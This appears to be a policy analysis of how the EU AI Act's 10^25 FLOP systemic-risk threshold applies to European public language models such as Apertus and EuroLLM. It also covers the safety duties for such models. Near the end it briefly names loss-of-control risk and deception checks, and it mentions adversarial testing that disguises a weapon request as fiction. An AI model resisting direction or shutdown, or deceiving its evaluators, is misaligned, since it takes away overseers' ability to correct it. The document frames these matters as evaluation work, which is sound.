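Switzerland has no equivalent of the AI Act. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It plans to change Swiss law mostly sector by sector and asked for a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament debates a bill only after consultation, so new rules are probably some years away. The convention has no compute threshold and does not make developers run the tests that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk.

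No Swiss state body appears to be responsible for testing general-purpose models for large-scale harm, whereas in France INESIA's members do this. The federal data protection commissioner can investigate how a developer uses personal data, but such an investigation would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. For now, the AI Office has more legal power to examine Apertus for such risks than any Swiss authority.

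Switzerland has people who could do the testing. An EPFL laboratory has worked with UNICC, the United Nations' computing centre, on a framework for evaluating the safety of language models. But EPFL also builds Apertus, so a Swiss testing body that relied on its researchers would need rules to keep them from assessing their own university's model.

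## Training compute of the current models against the systemic-risk threshold

None of today's public language models has crossed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Apertus 1.5 comes closest, at 72% to 79% of the threshold depending on the counting method. ALIA-40B is probably between 10% and 22%, and the models from EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and Tilde are all below 6%.

### The two thresholds

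Article 51 of the AI Act sets the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines give a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, for a model to count as general-purpose.

The Commission's working paper had suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). At that level, even OpenEuroLLM's small research models could have qualified. Some developers classify their models as general-purpose even below the final threshold of 10^23 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes one that took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

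### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these occur when the model processes the token, multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to reduce the error. This takes two operations per parameter to pass the error back to the previous layer, and two more to calculate how the parameter should change.

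For the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus, that gives 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token. Over 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the threshold. The developers' estimate is slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP (Hernández-Cano and colleagues).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B, including original training | 70 billion | 17.2 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 72% |
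| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| ALIA-40B | 40.4 billion | 4 to 9 trillion (inferred) | 1.0 to 2.2 × 10^24 | 10% to 22% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, including original training | 8 billion | 19.3 trillion | 9.2 × 10^23 | 9% |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5.4% |
| TildeOpen 30B | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 3.6% |
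| EuroLLM-9B | 9.2 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.2% |
| OpenEuroLLM reference models | 2 billion | Up to 4 trillion | Up to 4.8 × 10^22 | Up to 0.5% |

ALIA's figure is the least certain because it rests on a remark by Bergmanis and colleagues that models of similar size to TildeOpen are typically trained on two to four and a half times TildeOpen's 2 trillion tokens. The uncertainty makes no legal difference, since a model of ALIA's size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

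The table omits the Commission's own translation model, which builds on Mixtral, because the estimate needs a token count for Mixtral. Mixtral is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should include only the parameters in use.

The 6ND rule ignores most of the computation needed to compare each token with all the earlier ones in a passage. This computation grows with the length of the passage, so the omission hardly matters for ordinary training on passages of a few thousand tokens, but it matters a good deal when developers train a model to handle very long documents, as the Apertus team did for version 1.5.

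### What counts besides the main training run

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under Recital 111 of the Act, this includes compute used for activities and methods "intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment", including generating synthetic data (training text written by another AI model). The Commission's guidelines also count fine-tuning and synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

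For most of the current models, these extras add very little compute. The EuroLLM team fine-tuned its 22B model on about 10.6 million sample conversations in five passes (*EuroLLM-22B*). At an assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation, this took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.3% of the main run. The team also used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write about 1.7 million maths examples and a 32-billion-parameter one to grade them. Generating or reading text takes only two operations per parameter per token, because there is no backward pass, so this work added well under a thousandth of the main run's compute.

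Reinforcement learning can take much more compute. A model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so most of the compute may go into producing the attempts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after the main run.

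Erben and colleagues therefore propose counting any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, or that creates training material specific to the model in its current state. The proposal would exclude failed experiments, such as the Apertus team's first attempt at the opening stage of the 8B version of Apertus 1.5, which the team threw away partly because the launch scripts had missed some of the English, maths and code data.

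The study also suggests leaving out most synthetic data, since other developers can reuse it and nobody can easily tell how much of a dataset an AI model wrote. It acknowledges, however, that Recital 111 favours including this data. A developer close to the threshold should follow the recital and the Commission's guidelines, because the study is only advice.

Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, could make a much bigger difference. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a distilled model's compute includes that of the original, so that a company's smaller versions of a large model do not escape the rules. European teams train on text generated by foreign models, including some from DeepSeek and Meta. If that counted as distillation, a small public model's total could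 include the compute of a very large foreign one. This reading seems unlikely, because EuroLLM and ALIA are not smaller versions of those models, but the Commission could usefully rule it out.

### How close Apertus 1.5 comes

The Apertus team made version 1.5 by continuing to train the finished parameters of the first version, so the new compute adds to the old. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, which likewise means adding the two together.

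The 70B version was trained on another 2.01 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, and then 0.22 trillion more to extend its context window to 262,144 tokens (EPFL). This took about 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The team published how fast its chips worked in each stage, which allows a better estimate. At the longest context, each token took about three times as many operations as in the first stage. The stages add up to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. With the developers' figure for the first version, the total is about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 79% of the threshold.

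The team had intended to train the 70B version on twice as many tokens, which would have brought it to roughly 88% of the threshold, but stopped early to free computing power for its next model. Two more upgrades the size of version 1.5 would bring the total training compute almost exactly to the threshold, but the count would restart at zero for a successor trained from scratch.

These totals do not include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or synthetic data. EPFL puts the whole project's allocation at 9 million GPU-hours, of which the logged training runs for both sizes used about 2 million. The other 7 million went to other work, including the later training stages, experiments and evaluation. If the later training stages ran at 10% of the chips' rated speed, about 6 million of those hours would have to count towards the 70B version to put it over the threshold. That is very unlikely,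 but the team could settle this by publishing a total for all the stages that count.

### Estimating compute from GPU-hours

The second method multiplies the hours the chips ran by their top speed and by their utilisation, the share of that speed they reached. It works even when the model's size is unknown, so the AI Office could use it as soon as a project receives computing time.

The EuroLLM project has a grant of 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Germany. JUPITER uses Nvidia's GH200 chips, as does Alps, the Swiss machine behind Apertus. Their rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is 989 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation, the calculation is:

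2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This much compute is 21% of the threshold and about four times what was used to train EuroLLM-22B. It would be enough to train a new model of the same size on nearly 16 trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that the team uses every hour for one successful training run, which no real project does.

Utilisation is the weakest part of the estimate. For the 70B version of Apertus 1.5, it ranged from 20% to 33% across the three main stages. At those rates, the JUPITER grant would amount to between 1.4 and 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Thomson* (2026) applies this method to a family of models, and its result was 2.2 times as high with measured utilisation for each stage as with an assumed 30% throughout.

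Assuming that the chips run at full speed all the time gives an upper limit on training compute. For the JUPITER grant, this limit is 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, so the grant alone cannot produce a model above the threshold at that precision. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' top speed, would raise the limit to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but a realistic 30% utilisation would give only 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

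### Checking a developer's figure

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A large gap between the estimates would be a reason to look more closely.

An error of that size would not move EuroLLM-22B across the threshold, but it would take Apertus 1.5 from 79% of the threshold to 110%. Apertus has the best published records of these models. The main run of its first version used about 6 million GPU-hours. At the fastest rate the team recorded for version 1.5 on the same kind of chip, those hours give 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, within 4% of the developers' estimate. For TildeOpen, 1.5 million GPU-hours imply an average of 67 trillion operations per second per chip. This is about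 a fifth of the Apertus rate, which is plausible for LUMI's older AMD chips.

The study also suggests looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, protecting whistleblowers and keeping a database of large computing clusters. It warns that the AI Office's legal power to obtain data from cloud companies is unclear. Public models should be easier to check, because public supercomputing centres allocate the computing hours and record who used them. Comparing a consortium's reported compute with the centre's records could reveal an understatement.

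### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the estimated compute and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

It is hard to determine when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers can usually be sure one to three weeks before the final training run begins, because such expensive runs are planned in advance. They would ask for a first notice once the developer has decided how much compute to use, typically three to four weeks before training, then fuller information after training and again when the model is final. A public consortium may know even earlier, because it has to apply for computing time and say what the time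 is for.

Plans can also change during training. The Apertus team originally planned to train its first model on 9 trillion tokens but extended this to 15 trillion during the run (Hernández-Cano and colleagues). This raised the 70B version's compute from about 3.8 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same extension would have taken a model twice the size from 76% of the threshold to 126%, and the two-week notification period would have started when the team made the decision.

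### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52, a provider can argue in its notification that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. The provider has to show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission is not convinced, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

Public developers would often have a reasonable case against the presumption. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a multilingual model that uses much of its training compute on smaller languages may be far behind them. Its developers could submit benchmark results to show this, but they would be less likely to succeed if the model lagged in general knowledge yet did well at, say, finding software flaws. Contesting the presumption also takes legal and technical work, which a small university team may find almost as burdensome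 as some of the duties it hopes to avoid.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, dataset size, training compute, and the kinds of input and output, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. They also include benchmark results and how many people and businesses use the model.

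*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* relies on this route and cites the protein model's unusual inputs and outputs as a qualifying property. Apertus 1.5 now accepts images and audio, which is relevant under the same criterion, but understanding a photograph is much less worrying than designing a protein. Strong results on tests of dangerous abilities would be a far better reason to designate the current public language models.

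Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This criterion is awkward to apply to open models, which people can copy and run without registering. However, people must accept Apertus 1.5's usage policy before downloading it from Hugging Face, so its developers have some record of who downloaded it there.

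### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The main argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets, and it rises with cost, so the duties fall mostly on organisations that can afford them. Compute is also related to ability to some extent. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those with more training compute generally predicted text better. No other measure available before a model exists has all these advantages, so the study still recommends compute despite many reservations.

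One reservation about a compute threshold is that compute predicts a model's overall performance much better than its performance on particular tasks, including dangerous ones. Developers have also learned to get better results from small models with little extra compute. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test of school maths problems. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on that test from 45% to 68% with extra training that used only about 2% of the original compute.

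A model can also improve by doing more work after training, for example by reasoning at length or trying a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. The second model would be far below the EU's threshold. The paper also finds that no existing compute threshold imposes duties based on computing done after training.

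These are good reasons not to treat a model below the threshold as safe. They do not show that the AI Office should drop the threshold, because it only determines which models get a close look by default, and the Commission can designate others. The weakness is that the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold only after someone notices it.

### Raising the threshold

The compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If that pace has continued since lawmakers adopted the Act in mid-2024, the largest training runs now use about 30 times as much compute as they did then. The threshold has not changed, so it increasingly covers ordinary models as well as the most advanced ones it was meant to identify.

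Erben and colleagues recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. They also suggest tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. But they recognise that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, since the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the aim, which could be to cover only the leading models or every model that reaches a certain level of ability.

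At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Apertus 1.5 would be at 8% of the limit, and a successor trained with five times its compute would still fall below it. This would spare a university a heavy burden, but the AI Office would need grounds other than the compute presumption to examine what might be the most capable model freely downloadable from a European public institution.

The threshold of 10^25 was still in force in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training*. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change it but sets no formula or timetable.

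## The larger models now planned with public computing power

Apertus 1.5 reached roughly three quarters of the systemic-risk threshold on a single national supercomputer. In 2026, European governments and the Commission announced plans for much more computing power. They offered supercomputer time to a consortium that will build one very large open model, launched a research laboratory backed by seven countries, and invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. As a result, a public language model could cross the threshold, though it may not be the consortium's model.

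### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

On 13 February 2026 the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a European general-purpose model that outperforms the world's best. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a notice from Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre that hosts Leonardo, lists the conditions. The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the larger Apertus model, and a modular design such as a mixture of experts. The winner must publish the weights and architecture, and the model must comply fully with the AI Act.

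Universities could join a bid, but a company established and controlled in the EU had to lead it. Applicants also had to have built models with more than 100 billion parameters. The teams behind EuroLLM, ALIA and OpenEuroLLM have not built a model near that size. The winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, on one or more of its AI-optimised supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

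The winner is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission announced the result on 19 June 2026 and promised an open model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn has already worked at this scale. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists Domyn-Large, with 263 billion parameters, and the earlier Colosseum, with 355 billion. The company works with the chipmaker Nvidia and aims its models at regulated industries such as finance and defence.

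When the Commission named the winner, it gave no start date for training and did not say how many tokens the consortium would use or how many parameters the model would use for each token.

The published conditions require compliance with the AI Act but do not add a safety test. EUROPA could therefore release a 400-billion-parameter model below the threshold without testing it for large-scale harm, unless the Commission designated it. The competition's Guide for Applicants may include further requirements.

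### Why 400 billion parameters may not be enough to cross the threshold

The 6ND rule counts only the parameters used for each token, which in an ordinary "dense" model is all of them. In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts.

The designs below are illustrations, not EUROPA's plans. Each has 400 billion parameters in total and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the same number as the first Apertus did. The GPU-hour figures assume that JUPITER's chips run at 30% utilisation, which gives about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

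| Illustrative design | Parameters used per token | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, few active parameters | 30 billion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% | 2.5 million |
| Mixture of experts, many active parameters | 100 billion | 9.0 × 10^24 | 90% | 8.4 million |
| Dense | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 360% | 34 million |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold if it uses about 111 billion parameters per token. The dense model would cross it after 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through training. The smallest design in the table would need about 56 trillion tokens.

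That smallest design is realistic. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

Experts that are not used for one token are used for others, so a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts can store far more knowledge than a dense 30-billion-parameter model that takes about the same compute to train. The mixture-of-experts model could be quite capable and still fall outside the presumption of systemic risk.

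EuroHPC JU describes the size requirement a little differently, as computational capacity "equivalent to" at least 400 billion parameters. This probably refers to the total number of parameters, because the European Commission simply asks for more than 400 billion and the organisers encourage mixtures of experts. If it instead meant as much computation per token as a dense model of that size, the winner's model would almost certainly cross the threshold.

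### How much the prize could train

At 30% utilisation, a training run that just reaches the threshold takes about 9.4 million GPU-hours on JUPITER's chips, equivalent to about 1,070 chips running all year. JUPITER has roughly 24,000 chips. Running 2.5% of them (600 chips) for a year would provide 5.3 million GPU-hours, enough for 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 56% of the threshold.

The prize is a share of all EuroHPC's capacity, so the other machines would add to this and could bring the total close to the threshold. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could push the total past it. But EUROPA will need some of its hours for experiments and failed runs, and mixture-of-experts models often run at lower utilisation because the chips have to pass tokens between experts.

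The prize alone therefore doesn't provide enough computing power to train a dense 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, but it provides more than enough for a mixture of experts that uses 30 billion parameters per token. The resulting model will most likely fall below the threshold. Domyn could cross it by adding its own computing power or by starting from an existing model whose training compute would also count.

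The prize also looks small for a competition meant to produce a model that beats the world's best, since the largest training runs now use far more than 10^25 FLOP. EUROPA might still do well in the smaller EU languages, where the leading companies have put in less effort.

OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had also received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers. If all 10 million hours were on JUPITER, they would allow about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At the speed Tilde achieved on LUMI's older chips, they would allow only 2.4 × 10^24. The project is spreading its hours over several models. The 32-billion-parameter model now in training would use about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 19% of the threshold, if the partners trained it on as many tokens as Prelude.

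### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. Together with the Commission, they plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office.

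The laboratory will be a non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The governments have yet to settle their exact contributions, according to Paperjam's *IA*, so the public funding is less certain than the private funding.

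Its researchers will look for new AI designs, including models that learn to predict how their physical surroundings change. Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, sits on the advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

EFAI could have far more computing power than EUROPA. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year. AI agents write that site's articles and nobody reads them before publication, so the figure needs confirmation from an official source. It is at least physically plausible, since about 11,400 chips running all year would provide that much, roughly half the number in JUPITER.

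If the figure is right and the chips are as fast as JUPITER's, the hours would allow about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP a year at 30% utilisation, enough for ten threshold-sized training runs. At the speed Tilde achieved on LUMI, the same hours would be enough for two.

However, a research laboratory would not use all its computing power to train finished models. For Apertus 1.5, the logged training runs used about 2 million of the project's 9 million GPU-hours. At the same ratio, EFAI would have about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year for its main runs, even with the faster chips. It could train two models a year at the threshold, or one well above it.

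It is unclear whether EFAI will release any models. Le Fil IA describes EFAI as an open laboratory and Telecompaper expects it to work on frontier models, but a laboratory can publish its research without releasing model weights. If EFAI used its models only for research and kept them off the market, the AI Act's research exemptions would probably cover them, however much compute they used.

Some of EFAI's models may not be general-purpose either. A system that predicts how objects move might fall outside the legal definition, but it would probably qualify if it also held conversations. The 6ND rule may also misestimate the training compute of a new type of model, in which case EFAI would have to count the operations directly or work from GPU-hours.

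### The AI gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a very large computing centre for training and running AI models. The Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan proposed sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER has. Regulation 2026/150 created the legal basis for gigafactories at the start of 2026 and added them to EuroHPC's mandate.

The Commission opened the call for bids in July 2026. It is looking for up to seven sites, at a total cost of about €30 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain back the largest proposals. The Commission wants the sites to be running by mid-2028, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*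 (Euronews, 2026).

A site with 100,000 chips like JUPITER's could complete a training run at the threshold in about four days at 30% utilisation. A project using a tenth of those chips would need about 39 days, and newer chips would be faster. Once gigafactories are running, a university or start-up with a modest share of one could train a model above the threshold.

#### How public bodies get computing time

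The regulation allowed the EU and member states either to help pay to build the computing infrastructure or to commit to buying computing time. The Commission chose the second option for this call, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a group that campaigns for public digital infrastructure. Private consortia will raise the money and build the sites. Public authorities commit in advance to buying time once the computers are running, and get a guaranteed share in return.

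The EU can commit at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and the participating states must contribute at least as much as the EU does. The EU has committed €1 billion so far. It envisages another €4 billion, which depends on lawmakers approving the money in the budget that starts in 2028.

Unless the later €4 billion arrives, public bodies may have much less computing time than the headline figures suggest. If computing infrastructure made up nearly all of the €30 billion, 17% would be about €5.1 billion, almost exactly the two EU amounts combined. The €1 billion already committed would cover only about 3% of the total cost, or 7% with matching national money.

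#### Will the gigafactories make Europe more independent?

Open Future doubts it, mainly because private operators will need large customers for the rest of their capacity, and the call allows these to be global cloud companies. Such customers can keep control of the services they run at the site, and the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions may not apply to those services. Europe could end up subsidising computing centres that rely on the American companies it wants to depend on less.

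Open Future also objects that the EU is betting on a particular kind of AI. By building huge sites before there is demand for them, the EU assumes that European companies and researchers will need computing on this scale, and the investment steers them towards it.

The Commission argues that Europe needs its own AI for its future independence. In a September 2025 speech, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that gigafactories would help start-ups develop, train and run new models. According to the tender documents, the purchasing promise is meant to make private investment less risky, because operators know in advance that they will have some income. Operators that rely on a few large customers must present a plan, with deadlines, for attracting more customers from across Europe.

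Buying computing time protects the public from the risk of paying for computers that never run. But Open Future's objection about customers is hard to dismiss, because a site that costs more than €4 billion needs customers from its first day, and a plan to find European ones later may be difficult to enforce. As Stan points out, the chips will also come from American companies, whoever rents them.

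The public share's effect on public language models depends mostly on who can use it and for what. If governments reserve it for universities and start-ups, it could support several models above the threshold. If they use it mostly to run existing AI services for public administrations, it may not lead to any new models.

### Who is responsible for a model trained on public computers

EuroHPC will supply EUROPA's computing time, but that does not make it the model's provider, just as it is not TildeOpen's provider. The most likely provider is Domyn, which leads the consortium and is a permanent company that the AI Office can easily identify and contact.

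The Commission's role is less clear than in an ordinary research grant. It set the model's minimum size, required open weights and chose the winner, so one could argue that it is having the model developed. Under its own guidelines, it would become the provider only if it also placed the model on the market. If EUROPA releases the model under its own name, the Commission will instead supervise a model it selected and supported.

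A private consortium will operate each gigafactory, and public authorities will be customers. A start-up that trains a model with computing hours bought by public authorities would be that model's provider, as would a global company that trains one with hours it bought itself. If its founders set up EFAI as a legal entity, it would probably be the provider of any model it released. If they leave it as an agreement between governments and research institutes, its models would raise the same difficulties as OpenEuroLLM's.

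Checking a developer's compute against the computing centre's records may be harder at gigafactories, because a global customer that controls its own part of the site might not tell the operator what it is training.

### Computing time for safety tests

Neither the Grand Challenge nor the gigafactory call appears to reserve money or computing time for safety evaluation. Cineca and EuroHPC JU list no such reserve among the terms of the Challenge, and Open Future describes none in its account of the gigafactory call. The winner of the Challenge could use some of its computing hours for testing, but that would leave fewer for training.

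A reserve would not have to be large. Evaluators could run a substantial set of tests by putting a billion tokens through the dense 400-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter per token, this would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or one 45,000th of the training compute. Running a model is usually much less efficient than training it, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the tests would take about 7,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 53,000 GPU-hours in one percent of EUROPA's share of JUPITER.

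Evaluators need access to machines with enough memory to run these models. At 16 bits each, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, and a mixture-of-experts model generally has to keep all of them in memory even though it uses only a fraction at a time. On JUPITER, this requires at least nine chips working together. An evaluator without such a computer would have to rent one, use the provider's or ask a public centre for time.

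The Commission could solve this by setting aside 1% of each large grant of computing time for external evaluators. At the gigafactories, the EU and member states could offer part of their guaranteed time to the AI Office and national testing bodies. These bodies would still need people to design the tests and interpret the results, who are probably harder to find than computing time.

### When a public model might cross the threshold

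The first public language model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP seems most likely to appear in 2027 or 2028. This estimate is rough because it depends on designs and budgets that the developers may not have settled.

A successor to Apertus could be the first to cross the threshold. If the team trained it from scratch, it would need only about one and a half times the compute of the first version. At the best speed the team has recorded, reaching the threshold would take about 8.6 million GPU-hours. The Swiss project has received about that many for each version so far, but it used most of the hours for version 1.5 on other work. To cross the threshold, the project would need a larger allocation or would have to use nearly all of a similar one on a single run. A much larger Apertus could also stay below the threshold if it used a mixture of experts.

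EUROPA has one year of computing time. If it started soon after winning, it could finish a model in the second half of 2027, though the model would probably be below the threshold. EFAI plans to start work in spring 2027 and first has to hire researchers and agree on access to the supercomputers, so it is unlikely to finish a model of that size before 2028.

The gigafactories would remove most of the remaining limits on computing power, but not before mid-2028 even if construction goes to plan, and projects of this size often run late. If no earlier project has crossed the threshold by then, a model trained at a gigafactory could do so in late 2028 or 2029.

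The Commission could also push the date back by raising the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a single training run of that size would use nearly all of EFAI's reported hours for a year, though a gigafactory with 100,000 chips could finish it in about 39 days.

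## What the AI Act requires once a model has systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act briefly sets out four safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk, in addition to the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The voluntary Code of Practice gives the practical detail in a 40-page chapter on safety and security. A university-led consortium could find much of the scientific expertise it needs among its own staff, but it would have more trouble with security, keeping safety staff separate from researchers, and deciding whether to publish weights, which cannot be withdrawn once released.

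### The four duties

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (text reproduced on the website *EU AI Act*). The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, for instance by disguising a request for instructions for building a weapon as fiction.

The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The duty therefore applies before release, when someone could already steal the weights. The other two duties are to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

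*Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code shows providers what the AI Office expects, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

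### How the Code turns the duties into steps

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence of steps leading to a decision on whether to release the model.

The provider first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how the provider will assess risks, who is responsible, and which safeguards it will add if the model reaches a given level of ability. The provider must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. A consortium could start from *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation organisation METR based mainly on the Code.

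Next, the provider identifies the risks. It must include four specified risks and consider others, such as risks to privacy, public mental health and democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The provider then compares the results with limits it has set itself. For the four compulsory risks, these limits must be measurable levels of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For biological risk, a lower level might be answering textbook questions about pathogens, and a higher one might be guiding a beginner through laboratory work they would otherwise fail at. The provider must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider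 must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

Letting providers set their own limits is a weakness, though they must justify those limits to the AI Office. They do so partly in a model report, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and gives the test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Providers must give the Office access to the report by the time they release the model. If the Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The Code doesn't require the Office to approve a model before release, so the Office may not read the full report until the model is public.

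After release, the provider must monitor how people use the model and update the report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. It must also give some external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. In most cases, it cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

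### Testing for the four specified risks

The Code lists testing methods, such as human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. It doesn't assign these methods to particular risks, so the table pairs each risk with tests that suit it.

| Risk | Harm to look for | Suitable tests | Main needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | The model helps someone make or use a weapon | Questions written by experts; uplift studies on harmless stand-in tasks | Specialists in each field; secure storage for questions and answers |
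| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model | Long independent tasks in a sealed computing environment; checks for deception | AI safety researchers; access to the model's reasoning and internal calculations |
| Cyber offence | The model makes large-scale, sophisticated attacks easier | Finding software flaws; attacking practice networks | Security engineers; an isolated network |
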